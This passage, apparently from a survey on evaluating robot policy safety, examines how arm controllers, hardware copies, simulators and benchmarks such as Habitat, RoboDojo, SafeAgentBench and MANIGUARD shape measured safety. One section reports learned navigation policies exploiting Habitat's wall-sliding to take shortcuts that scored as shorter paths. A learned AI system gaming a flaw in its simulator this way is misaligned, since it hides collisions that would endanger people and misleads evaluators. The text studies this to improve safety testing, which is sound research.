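Two labs can build policies on different pretrained models and still test them on the same type of robot. The robot's sensors, limits and automatic reactions then affect both labs' results, and researchers running a safety test may credit a policy with something the robot did automatically. Several teams have repeated experiments on copies of one robot, but tests of the same methods on different robots are much rarer.

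### What a Franka arm contributes to a result

Franka Robotics' *Franka Research 3* describes the successor to the Panda arm. The newer arm carries up to 3 kilograms and reaches 855 millimeters. Each of its seven joints has a sensor that measures torque, or turning force. The arm's controller reads these sensors 1,000 times a second and uses the readings to estimate how hard something is pushing against the arm.

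A policy usually reacts to a collision more slowly than the arm's controller does. If the policy sends 25 commands a second and the arm's hand moves at 0.5 meters per second, the hand travels 20 millimeters between commands but only half a millimeter between the controller's sensor readings.

The controller compares the estimated forces and torques with two thresholds, according to ROS's *Class Robot*, which documents Franka's programming library. Above the lower threshold, the controller reports a contact and the arm keeps moving. Above the upper one, it registers a collision and the arm stops. Users set both thresholds, so the same model of arm may stop at different forces in different labs.

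Even the same setting can allow different forces, because torque equals force times distance from the joint. If a lab sets the base joint to stop at 20 newton-meters, a push 0.8 meters from the joint's axis stops the arm at 25 newtons, but a push 0.2 meters away has to reach 100 newtons to stop it. Users can also set limits on the estimated force at the hand.

The arm has speed and acceleration limits too, and it aborts a motion at once if a command breaks them. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives different limits for the two generations of the arm:

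| Limit for the hand | Panda | Franka Research 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.7 m/s | 3.0 m/s |
| Acceleration | 13 m/s² | 9 m/s² |

At its top speed, the hand of the Panda's successor has about three times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as the Panda's. A policy that never hit anything dangerously hard on a Panda could do so on the newer arm.

On the newer arm, the speed limit for each joint also falls as the joint nears the end of its range:

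speed limit = √(2 × braking rate × distance left) − margin

For the first joint, the braking rate is 6 radians per second squared and the margin is 0.66 radians per second. With 0.5 radians of travel left, the speed limit is about 1.8 radians per second, and with 0.1 radians left it is about 0.4. The arm would therefore carry out a command of 1 radian per second in the first position but abort it in the second, and a lab might record the abort as a policy failure.

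A software update can change these limits on every arm that receives it. ROS reports that Franka's system version 5.9.0 widened the joints' range of motion. Two labs with the same model of arm may therefore have different limits if only one has installed the update.

### How an arm can make a policy look gentle

Suppose a policy pushes a gripper against a person's hand, which is resting on a table. The force rises by 10 newtons for each millimeter the gripper advances, and the gripper moves at 0.5 meters per second. An arm that stops automatically at 40 newtons does so after 8 milliseconds, ignoring braking distance. An arm with no automatic stop keeps going until the policy sends a new command. At 25 commands a second, that could take 40 milliseconds, by which time the force would be 200 newtons.

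A test with a limit of 100 newtons would pass the policy on the first arm and fail it on the second, although the policy sent the same commands to both. The automatic stop also ends the attempt before anyone can see whether the policy would have backed away or pushed harder.

An automatic stop is less useful against the first blow of a hard impact, which can be over before the arm slows down. The force of that blow depends mainly on the arm's speed and mass and on what it hits. Findings about where and how fast a policy moves the arm should therefore carry over to other arms more easily than findings about contact forces. The handover tests in two physics engines, described earlier, showed a similar pattern.

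The Franka's stops don't guarantee that it is safe around people. Franka Robotics states that when researchers control the arm directly, "internal supervision only prevents self-damage", and users have to add their own rules to protect people. Many labs use this mode because it lets them run their own control programs.

Other arms detect collisions differently. FANUC America's *Collision Detection* describes a system for industrial arms that monitors unexpected torque and stops the arm, mainly to protect equipment. The reaction after contact can also vary. *IROS2022 collision experiment data*, from the Technical University of Munich, compares several programmed reactions, including one in which the robot stops, then pulls back a tenth of a second later. Two labs using the same policy and threshold could get different results because their arms react differently.

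Labs could separate the policy's behavior from the arm's with data they already have. The Franka reports forces, contacts and collisions as it moves, so a lab could publish its thresholds, the commands the policy sent and the number of automatic stops. Readers could then distinguish a policy that triggered 30 stops in 500 attempts from one that triggered none, even if neither exceeded the force limit.

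### Experiments on copies of one robot

In *REPLAB*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed a small, cheap work cell that other labs could copy. A WidowX arm hangs from the ceiling of a frame 70 centimeters long, with a camera fixed beside it. The team built two cells and reused the first cell's camera calibration in the second. The average calibration error was 0.87 centimeters in the first cell and 1.52 centimeters in the second, which they considered tolerable for a gripper that opens to 3 centimeters.

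To compare the cells, the researchers scattered 20 objects on the floor of each and had the arm make 60 attempts to pick them up. They repeated this test three times per cell, and the number of objects cleared rose at nearly the same rate in both. The paper is inconsistent about the grasping method, which is a neural network trained on data from both cells in the text but a simple geometric rule that needs no training in the figure's caption. If it was the network, the agreement is less impressive, because the network had already learned from each cell.

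The copies weren't identical. In the horizontal plane, one arm reached only about 87% of the commanded coordinates and the other 95%, so each needed its own correction. Yang and colleagues also expected their trained networks to need about 4,000 more practice grasps, or a day and a half of data collection, to work in a new cell with unfamiliar lighting and backgrounds. One team built both cells, so the work was repeated within a lab but not reproduced by another team.

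*ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) came closer to a true reproduction. It introduced a three-fingered robot hand costing $3,500 and a four-legged robot costing $4,200. Separate groups 60 miles apart built copies of the hand from the written instructions and a few emails, without visiting each other. The researchers trained policies on hands at both sites and also ran policies on a hand that had not been used to train them. They concluded that the copies reproduced the behavior.

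Motors also broke at a similar rate at the two sites, roughly two per 1,000 hours of training. One site recorded 19 broken motors in about 9,000 hours, and the other recorded 10 in about 5,000. These figures are approximate and include the period when the team was still developing the robots.

ROBEL also counts how often a joint nears the end of its range, moves too fast or draws too much current, which most benchmarks still don't measure. Ahn and colleagues found that policies could complete a task and still often break these limits. The counts mainly concern damage to the robot, but a joint that moves too fast can also injure someone.

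The clearest evidence that copies of a robot differ comes from Duckietown, a model town with small two-wheeled robots that steer using a camera. In *Integrated Benchmarking and Design for Reproducible and Accessible Evaluation of Robotic Agents*, Tani, Daniele and colleagues (2020) ran the same lane-following program on one robot, on three copies and in two labs, and measured how much the robot's distance from the center of the lane varied.

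| Test | Runs | Standard deviation of position |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, one lab | 9 | 1.3 cm |
| Three robots, one lab | 3 on each robot | 3.4 cm |
| Two labs, in Zurich and Chicago | 6 in each lab | 2.5 cm |

Differences between the three copies of the robot account for about 85% of the variance in the results, though an estimate from three robots is rough. Variances add when their causes are independent, so subtracting the variation between runs leaves √(3.4² − 1.3²), or about 3.1 centimeters, from differences between the copies. Moving to a second lab added no visible spread beyond what the different copies had already produced.

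A lab that owns one robot can't measure this variation, because every run includes that robot's own error. Tani and colleagues recommend testing on several copies and reporting the spread, much as reinforcement learning researchers report results for several random seeds.

### What copying a robot leaves open

All three projects kept the robot design the same. Their success shows that a team can follow instructions and build a set-up that behaves much like the original. Many robotics papers don't make this possible. In the earlier model, matched hardware reduces the differences between labs, σ²_L, but leaves the platform effect in every result. If the ROBEL hand's rubbery contact with an object makes a poor grasp succeed, it will also do so in a lab 60 miles away.

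Copies of a robot can also share a serious flaw that the usual tests would never find. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a Bluetooth weakness in several Unitree robots, including the Go2 robot dog and the G1 humanoid. It allowed someone nearby to take complete control of a robot, which could then take over others within range, so many robots could have become dangerous at the same time. Many labs could have reproduced one another's walking tests on these robots without discovering the weakness.

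### Comparing policies within each lab

Exact copies may be impossible to build. *Towards Using Multiple Iterated, Reproduced, and Replicated Experiments with Robots (MIRRER)* (Norton and Flynn, 2024) cites a 2022 project called RB2, in which performance varied by 20% when researchers repeated an experiment in a second lab. The RB2 team concluded that absolute scores on a benchmark task mean little. They proposed that each lab run both an established policy and the new one on its own robot and report which did better, with the rankings then combined across labs.

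A badly calibrated arm affects both policies, so its effect largely cancels out, as other shared losses do. Norton and Flynn point out that the method is harder to use when the new component is hardware, because each lab would have to buy or build the older gripper as well as the new one.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's TRI LBM Team (2025) also gives more weight to relative results, because it could raise or lower any success rate by making the task easier or harder. The team compared a policy trained on a single task, a policy trained on many tasks, and a policy trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on the test task. On tasks from the training data, the fine-tuned policy did best overall and the general one worst. This ranking held both in the usual conditions and when the robot station changed,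 but it was tested within only one institute.

Pranav Atreya and colleagues introduced RoboArena in 2025 to compare robot policies across many labs, starting with testers at seven universities. Each tester chooses a task and a scene, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and records which did better. The team ranked seven policies from more than 600 comparisons and reports that this ranking was more accurate than one from conventional centralized testing.

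The testers' freedom to choose is an advantage, because the ranking covers kitchens, desks and objects that no single lab would have set up. But every lab used the DROID hardware set-up, built around a Panda arm, so RoboArena can show that a ranking holds across rooms and tasks, but not that it would hold on another arm. Testers' preference for one policy over the other also doesn't show whether either was safe.

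### Ten methods on three arms

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of rankings across robots. It tested ten methods on three two-armed robots, built from the ARX X5, the Piper and the Piper X. Each robot had six tasks of its own, such as stacking bowls or hanging mugs, and each method made ten attempts at each task. Three people scored every attempt without knowing which method they were watching. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give credit for partial progress.

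| Method | ARX X5 | Piper | Piper X |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 27.7 (1st) | 32.0 (1st) | 9.1 (1st) |
| InternVLA-A1 | 10.0 (3rd) | 23.2 (2nd) | 2.7 (2nd) |
| GalaxeaVLA | 3.4 (7th) | 22.0 (3rd) | 1.7 (3rd) |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 15.0 (2nd) | 7.6 (7th) | 1.2 (5th) |
| X-VLA | 6.8 (6th) | 15.9 (4th) | 0.1 (9th) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 9.3 (4th) | 6.8 (8th) | 1.4 (4th) |
| π0 | 8.1 (5th) | 9.0 (6th) | 0.3 (8th) |
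| StarVLA-α | 0 (joint 8th) | 12.0 (5th) | 0.5 (7th) |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0 (joint 8th) | 4.0 (9th) | 0.7 (6th) |
| DM0 | 0 (joint 8th) | 0 (10th) | 0 (10th) |

The best and worst methods kept their places on all three robots, but the order in between changed a great deal. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is between 0.51 and 0.64 for the three pairs of robots. Without π0.5 and DM0, it falls to between 0.10 and 0.37, so the ranking of the other eight methods on one robot poorly predicts their ranking on another.

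The tasks, rather than the robots, may explain the changes in ranking. Each robot had different tasks, so a method could move up or down depending on how well the new ones suited it. On the Piper, stacking bowls and standing up bottles accounted for all 11 of InternVLA-A1's successes and 11 of π0.5's 13. The success counts are also small. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 completed 5 of 60 attempts on the ARX X5 and 2 of 60 on the Piper. On the Piper X, only π0.5 completed any task, so most of that ranking depends on slight differences in partial progress.

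Chen and colleagues repeated the whole test three times with three of the methods. The overall success rates were stable, with standard deviations of at most 1.3 percentage points, but on one task the standard deviation was about 15 points. The repeats didn't cover variation between training runs, because the team trained each method only once per robot.

The three robots are also not fully independent platforms. AgileX makes both the Piper and the Piper X. All three robots worked at the same type of test station, with the same lighting, one head camera and two wrist cameras, and the team recorded training demonstrations the same way for each. A weakness that comes from the cameras or the demonstrations could therefore appear on all of them. A clearer test would run the same tasks on all three robots and on a fourth that differs more, such as a heavier industrial arm.

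The tests revealed a hazard that isn't reflected in the scores. DM0 often sent unstable commands that made the robot move erratically, and people had to watch it closely or step in. It scored zero on every task, the same score a policy that never moved would get. Chen and colleagues note that in simulation such commands might only lower the score, while on a real robot they can damage the machine or cause unsafe contact.

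### The case for standard hardware

Supporters of standard robots argue that when every lab uses its own arm, camera and objects, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from a better method. The TRI LBM Team link the lack of standard hardware to the field's reliance on simulated benchmarks. A shared robot would let labs compare methods on real machines, which at least have real friction and sensor noise.

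Yang and colleagues also argue that results from standard hardware generalize better than they used to. Older control methods depended closely on the details of a gripper or an arm, but a learning method can train on whichever robot a lab has. They therefore expect a method that does well on one robot to do well on others, although they accept that a policy trained on one robot probably won't work on another. They add that people operating existing robots by remote control can do much harder tasks than programs can, so the main obstacle is control rather than hardware.

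RoboDojo's results support that last point. Human operators completed every attempt on all three robots, while the best method completed 12.8%. The evidence that performance on one robot predicts performance on another is weaker, because RoboDojo's middle rankings changed so much. The argument also concerns how well methods work, so it gives no reason to expect a policy's collisions to be equally harmful on an arm that is heavier or has no automatic stop.

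Shared hardware also lets labs pool their data. Yang and colleagues collected more than 92,000 grasp attempts with two cells and invited other labs to add more. Recordings from matching robots are easier to combine because camera images, joint readings and commands mean the same thing on each robot.

Low cost may be the strongest argument for standard robots. A REPLAB cell cost about $2,000 in 2019, and 20 of them cost less than two Baxter robots, which were common in research at the time. Tani and colleagues put the cost of the Robotarium, a shared robot laboratory at Georgia Tech, at $2.5 million. Cheap robots let more labs take part and check one another's work.

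Standard robots also make rare dangers easier to find. One REPLAB cell made about 2,500 grasp attempts a day. By the earlier calculation, a day without a dangerous event would be evidence against any rate above about one in 830 attempts, while ten attempts without one at a RoboDojo task could still miss an event that occurs in a quarter of attempts. A lab with limited money could use cheap standard robots to search for rare failures and keep a few tests for a different type of arm, to check whether those failures recur and whether new ones appear.

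## Whether results in simulation hold on real robots

Most of the results described so far come from simulators, but only real robots can hurt people. Researchers measure how well a simulator predicts performance on a real robot by testing the same policies on both and comparing the scores.

### The sim-vs-real correlation

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, argue that a simulator can be useful without copying the real world exactly, as long as the method that does better in simulation also does better on a robot. They measure this with the sim-vs-real correlation (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

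SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²)

Here sᵢ is the score of policy i in simulation, rᵢ is its score on the real robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means simulated scores are almost no help in predicting real ones.

The table shows an invented example with four policies.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Simulation minus average | Robot minus average |
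|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | +15 | +20 |
| B | 80% | 34% | +5 | +4 |
| C | 70% | 26% | −5 | −4 |
| D | 60% | 10% | −15 | −20 |

The products of the last two columns add up to 640, and their squares add up to 500 and 832. The SRCC is therefore 640/√(500 × 832), or about 0.99, even though the simulator overstates every success rate by 40 to 50 percentage points. Someone could use the simulator to choose between A and D, but they would be badly misled if they expected A to succeed 90% of the time.

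### Robots that slid along walls

Habitat simulates the inside of buildings. In its 2019 challenge, teams built policies that steer a virtual robot to a given point using a camera. Kadian and colleagues tested whether scores under the challenge's settings predicted performance on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. They set up cardboard obstacles in three arrangements in a 6.5 by 10 meter room and scanned each arrangement to make a copy in Habitat. They trained nine policies with the same network design but different sensors and training settings. Each policy made five trips through each arrangement, three times in simulation and three times on the robot, for a total of 810 runs.

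In simulation, all but one of the policies succeeded almost every time. On the robot, their success rates varied widely, and the SRCC for success was only 0.18. For a score that gives successful trips more credit for shorter paths, the SRCC was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order on the robot.

Much of the problem came from how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Policies trained by trial and error learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts. Habitat measured each step as a straight line, even if the line passed through the wall, so some paths counted as shorter than the shortest possible route. Sliding failed on the LoCoBot, which stops when its bump sensors touch something.

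Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the SRCC to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and reduced reversed pairs to five. The challenge had also used no movement error, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding.

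This is a clear example of a shared blind spot that matters for safety. A safety test should record when a robot hits a wall, but in Habitat the robot could slide along the wall and keep moving towards the goal. Every team in the challenge used the same setting, so comparing teams could not reveal the problem. Testing in a second simulator might not have revealed it either, because MINOS and DeepMind Lab also let agents slide by default. Kadian and colleagues write that the behavior was common in simulators built on game engines.

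The mechanism is better established than the numbers. With nine policies, a standard 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. The tests used one robot in one room, with boxes that its sensors could easily detect. The researchers also used the same real trips to choose the best settings and to calculate the final correlation, so it would probably be lower for new policies or another room. Only three of the nine policies had trained with sliding on, so learning to exploit sliding can't be the whole explanation. Sliding also helps a policy that hits a wall by accident, because the simulated robot keeps moving.

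### Sliding after 2020

Five years later, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, found sliding still switched on in the code of FGPrompt, a published method for steering a robot to the place shown in a photograph. FGPrompt's reported success rate of 92% was close to the 94% of DEBiT, a much larger system whose code had sliding off. Monaci and colleagues trained and tested both designs with and without sliding. Without it, the success rate of FGPrompt's design fell from 83.6% to 31.7%, while DEBiT's fell only from 90.5% to 81.7%. Turning off sliding widened the gap between them from 7 percentage points to 50.

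Most published code for that task now turns sliding off, but leaving it on is still common in research on robots that follow written directions. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six such systems in Habitat with sliding on and off. Without sliding, their success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points. OmniNav dropped from 67.5% to 31.4%, and from first place to third. Only three of the papers surveyed in the study state which setting they used.

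With sliding on, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful trips included contact with an obstacle. Some programs detect collisions by checking whether the robot has failed to move. This method missed the contact in 78% to 88% of the trips that had any, because a sliding robot keeps moving. Sliding also inflated success rates, but Pham and colleagues didn't retrain the systems to work without it, so some of the success lost when it was turned off may come from the unfamiliar setting. These results come only from simulation, and "contact" means that Habitat cut a movement short, whatever the force.

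### Matching the simulation to the robot

Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, compared five pretrained vision encoders. They tested policies built with these encoders on a Franka arm, a three-fingered robot and a wheeled robot. For most of the tasks, they then compared the real results with those from CortexBench, a standard set of simulated tasks, and from their own simulation, which they matched to the real set-up in details such as the objects, the camera position and the number of demonstrations. The correlation between simulated and real results (SRCC) was −0.475 for CortexBench and 0.895 for the matched simulation.

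Both figures are based on only four tasks: pushing a cube, reaching a point, picking up a bottle and opening a drawer. Each vision model contributes one data point per task, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between tasks. On the real robots, reaching a point succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, while scores for pushing the cube were between 34% and 46%. A simulation in which the same tasks are easy can get a high SRCC without separating good models from bad ones. Within each task, the correlations for the matched simulation were lower, between 0.66 and 0.79, each based on five models.

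The negative correlation needs the same caution. Only one of the four tasks, pushing the cube, was the same in CortexBench, and the others had similar counterparts. The correlation could be negative because some of these counterparts were much easier or harder than the real tasks, even if models that did better in the benchmark also did better on robots.

Silwal and colleagues also trained separate policies for the matched simulation and the robots, one set on simulated demonstrations and the other on real ones. When they ran the simulation-trained policies on the real Franka, none ever reached the point or picked up the bottle, although all had succeeded at least 70% of the time in simulation. A high SRCC for vision models therefore doesn't mean that a policy trained in simulation will work on a robot.

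### Evaluators for policies trained on real data

Many newer policies learn from recordings of real robots, so researchers can run the same policy in simulation and on the robot. SimplerEnv was an early benchmark of this kind. In late 2025, *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) still described it as the only established one, though limited to a few skills and objects and one camera view. SimplerEnv also introduced a measure called the mean maximum rank violation. A violation occurs when one policy beats another in simulation but not on the robot. The measure averages each policy's worst violation, and zero means that the two rankings agree.

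REALM simulates the DROID set-up, which uses a Panda arm. Sedlacek and colleagues adjusted 14 settings for friction and inertia in the simulated joints until the simulated arm closely followed three movements recorded on a real one. They then tested three policies on seven tasks in nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts. Some pairs included changes such as a different camera angle.

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference, is a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks. Its real-robot results are ratings from RoboArena, the comparison across universities described earlier. *GSWorld* (2025) and *DREAM* (2026) instead rebuild real scenes in simulation, and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) uses a simulator learned from data.

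| Study | Policies compared | Agreement with real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Sedlacek and colleagues | 3 | Strong correlation (p < 0.001) |
| Yang and colleagues | 4 | Correlation of 0.68, same ranking |
| *GSWorld* | 2 | Same order on three tasks, a tie on the real robot in the fourth |
| *DREAM* | 3 | Correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, same ranking |
| *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* | 4, plus partly trained versions | Strong correlations on four tasks |

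*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with RoboArena's results for picking up objects. The correlations for opening and closing things are also positive but less certain, because there were fewer attempts on real robots.

These results are encouraging, but the studies compare very few policies. With three policies, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level, so even 0.99 could be due to chance. Two unrelated rankings of four policies match exactly one time in 24. REALM's statistics are stronger because they combine policies, tasks and conditions, but part of the correlation may again arise because some tasks are easier than others. Including partly trained policies can also raise a correlation, since they are likely to do badly both in simulation and on real robots.

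*X2Real* (2026) tested only one policy, so its correlation between simulated and real results shows whether the same tasks are hard in both settings, not which policy is better. The correlation was 0.96 for general tasks but fell to 0.74 when the researchers added three precision tasks. In one task, the policy put glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts but never in simulation.

Simulated success rates can be too low or too high. They were 6 to 20 percentage points too low in *GSWorld* and mostly 7 to 14 points too low in *DREAM*. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which uses a cheap hobbyist arm, they were 9 to 31 points too high. One policy there put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real bin was much lighter and easier to push away. No single correction would make the simulated rates match the real ones across these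 studies.

Which layer of the platform most needs to match reality also depends on the task. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports the correlation between simulated and real results with either color matching or physics matching left out. For pushing a T-shaped block, the correlation was 0.529 without matched colors and 0.905 without matched physics. For packing a toy, leaving out the physics did more harm, as the correlation was 0.805 without matched colors and 0.694 without matched physics. An ordinary scene in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab reached only 0.237 for threading a rope.

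Sedlacek and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, checked their simulator only against the robot it imitates. Both used DROID's Panda set-up, as did RoboArena's results for picking up objects in *MolmoSpaces*. RoboLab lets users substitute another robot, but no test on a real robot supports the resulting scores. REALM supports only one robot because aligning the simulated controls is complicated, which suggests that each new robot would need its own alignment and check. *SO-101 Bench* adds a very different arm, but it too compares a simulated arm with a real one of the same type.

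REALM and RoboLab are also starting to form a shared platform. Both run on NVIDIA's Isaac software and test several of the same policies, so an error in Isaac's physics engine could affect both.

### Correlation for success and for harm

A simulator can predict success well and harm badly because, as in the bowl task, a successful attempt can still include a collision. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a real robot succeeded in 61.1% of attempts both with and without a program that overrides dangerous commands. It had no collisions in 18 attempts with the program but a collision rate of 27.8% without it, a difference that success rates alone would not show.

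Rare harm is even harder to compare. If no policy causes harm in simulation, every sᵢ equals the average, so the denominator of the SRCC formula is zero and the correlation is undefined. Small tests on real robots can also fail to show a difference between policies. Suppose one policy injures someone in one of every 1,000 attempts and another in one of every 200. If each makes 30 attempts, there is an 83% chance that neither injures anyone. By the earlier calculation, the 18 attempts without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 15%.

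In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly measured the correlation between harm in simulation and harm on a real robot, testing three policies on a Franka arm and in a matching simulation. In the Clutter task, the arm had to take an object from crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the Cabinet task, it had to open a drawer without knocking over objects. They repeated both tasks after changing the target's appearance or moving the objects. Each policy made 30 attempts per task and condition, both in simulation and on the real arm, so each figure below is based on 90 attempts.

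| Task and conditions | Successes in simulation | Successes on the robot | Safety violations in simulation | Safety violations on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, usual | 57 | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed | 41 | 49 | 0 | 53 |
| Cabinet, usual | 23 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Cabinet, changed | 10 | 10 | 19 | 37 |

Across the twelve combinations of policy, task and condition, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation for safety violation rates was 0.09. A lab that used only the simulation would have reported no violations in the Clutter task, while the real arm had 53 in 90 attempts under changed conditions. In the changed Cabinet task, the safety ranking of the policies reversed. π0.5 had the fewest violations in simulation (4 of 30) and the most on the real arm (19), while GR00T N1.6 had the most in simulation (9) and the fewest on the real arm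 (4).

The kind of failure carried over better than its frequency. GR00T sometimes knocked an object over before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the robot. Some of the disagreement may also come from the scoring, because a program judged the simulated attempts and a person judged the real ones. The real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and 0.09 is a rough estimate because it comes from three policies on one arm. But these violations were common, so rarity can't explain why the simulation failed to predict them.

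Other evidence is more favorable. Silwal and colleagues counted collisions for six navigation policies in simulation and on a real wheeled robot. The correlation between the two counts is 0.92, but it falls to 0.61 without one policy that collided far more than the rest. The simulated counts were 3 to 14 times as high as the real ones. *OopsieVerse* (2026) reports that training with information about damage in simulation reduced unsafe behavior by a real Panda robot arm, such as toppling fragile objects or spilling water on a laptop, from 75% to 15% of attempts, with 20 attempts per method. The policies received the positions of objects directly, so the test did not cover mistakes caused by differences between simulated and real images.

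Simulators can also record collisions that would not happen in reality. *VLPSA* (2026) tested a safety filter in MuJoCo, where the simplified shapes used to calculate contact can extend beyond an object's visible surface. The visible surfaces overlapped in 89% of the recorded collisions without the filter and 41% of those with it. Counting every recorded collision would therefore understate the filter's effectiveness.

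Measuring an SRCC for rare harm would take far more real testing than these studies included. If a policy causes harm in 1% of attempts, recording about 20 cases takes 2,000 attempts. At six minutes per attempt, the pace of the LoCoBot trips, testing one policy would take 200 hours and testing nine would take 1,800. Kadian and colleagues needed 40.5 hours for all their real tests.

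## Which embodied safety findings have been checked on a second platform

Peng and colleagues compared safety violations in simulation with those on a real Franka arm. This is unusual, because most embodied safety benchmarks use a single simulator or show a model pictures and ask what it would do. Replications by other teams are hard to find.

### The main benchmarks

Several benchmarks test whether a language model makes safe plans for a household robot. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) and *AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) both use AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. *SAFERELBENCH* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses another household simulator, BEHAVIOR-1K, to test whether a model takes precautions in time, for example by removing an object before moving whatever is holding it up.

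Other benchmarks test policies that control a robot's movements. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds hazards to tasks in RoboTwin, while *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) applies safety rules to LIBERO and RoboCasa365. VLA-Arena has 170 tasks in 11 suites, some of them about safety, according to *LoopVLA* (2026). That paper follows the official set-up and reports average task success across all the suites, which doesn't show how safely a policy behaved.

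Two benchmarks use no simulator. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a set of text, image and video questions that draws on injury reports and safety standards. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows models frames from AI-generated videos of robots at work.

| Benchmark | Simulator | Robot | Models tested | Headline result | Second platform |
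|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | AI2-THOR | Simulated household robot | Nine agent designs, mainly with GPT-4 | At most 10% of direct hazardous instructions refused | None |
| AGENTSAFE | AI2-THOR | Simulated household robot | Five general models | 2% to 90% refused, depending on model and type of harm | None |
| ASIMOV-2.0 | None | None | General AI models | Measures recognition of danger, not behavior | Not applicable |
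| VLA-Arena | Simulated manipulation tasks | Simulated arm | VLAs | Policies took too little account of safety constraints | None listed |
| SafeVLA-Bench | LIBERO, RoboCasa365 | Mainly the Panda | 27 policy and benchmark pairings | Policies with over 90% success on LIBERO unsafe in 18–28% of attempts | Partly |
| SAFERELBENCH | BEHAVIOR-1K | Simulated household robot | Seven general models | 52–73% of tasks completed, 16–40% completed safely | None |
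| ForesightSafety-VLA | RoboTwin | Five simulated types | Four policies in full, six in part | 13–38% of successes unsafe | None |
| EmbodiSafety | None | Robots in generated videos | 16 general and robot-oriented models | Best model fully correct in 56–62% of cases | None |
| MANIGUARD | Matched to a real set-up | Franka | Three policies | Violation rates in simulation and reality barely correlated | Real Franka, same team |

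SafeVLA-Bench counts only partly because, as noted earlier, LIBERO and RoboCasa365 share an engine and usually an arm.

In their April 2026 survey, Li and colleagues list 17 safety benchmarks and mark 15 as simulation only. The original papers on SafeAgentBench and AGENTSAFE support that label. The entry for ASIMOV looks wrong, because the survey itself describes the benchmark as a test of decisions against written rules, and the newer version consists of questions. The count of 15 is therefore approximate. The number of separate platforms is smaller, since at least three of the benchmarks use LIBERO tasks and two use AI2-THOR.

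### A planning test: SafeAgentBench

In SafeAgentBench, a language model receives an instruction and a picture from the robot's viewpoint. It writes a plan from a set of 17 actions, such as finding, breaking or pouring something, and a program carries out the steps in AI2-THOR.

The benchmark has 450 hazardous tasks and 300 safe ones for comparison. Of the hazardous tasks, 300 give direct instructions, such as breaking a vase. Another 100 describe a danger at four levels of detail, from "Causing harm to property" to putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on. The last 50 combine chores with a safety requirement. For example, the robot has to cook a potato and water a plant, but must turn off the stove burner within two steps of turning it on.

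Completing a hazardous task or skipping the safety requirement in a chore counts as unsafe. For the direct instructions, Yin and colleagues use a program to check the final state of the objects, such as whether a vase is broken, and separately have GPT-4 judge whether the plan would have worked. People agreed with GPT-4's judgments about 90% to 92% of the time.

The researchers added GPT-4 partly because AI2-THOR has no "wet" state. The robot pours by turning a container upside down, but the simulator can't record that water has reached an electrical socket. The simulator's unstable physics can also cause accidental collisions that stop a workable plan. Because the model only chooses actions, the test doesn't measure how hard the robot grips or how fast it moves. The program checks the states of objects and doesn't check for injuries to people.

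Switching between the two scoring methods can by itself change how the agents rank. The Lota-Bench design completed 60% of the direct hazardous instructions when scored by object states, the highest rate among the nine designs. When scored by GPT-4, its rate was 38%, the sixth highest.

A low completion rate can also come from incompetence. Let θ be the chance that an agent completes a safe task it accepts, and α the chance that it notices a danger and fails on purpose. Yin and colleagues assume that

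success on accepted hazardous tasks = θ(1 − α)

Subtracting this from θ leaves θα, the rate of deliberate failure. For example, if an agent completed 70% of safe tasks and 56% of hazardous ones, its rate of deliberate failure would be 14%. The calculation assumes that both sets of tasks are equally difficult, and their plans have almost the same average length. For all nine designs, poor planning explained more failures than caution did, so an agent that planned better but was no more cautious would complete more hazardous tasks.

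### A physical test: ForesightSafety-VLA

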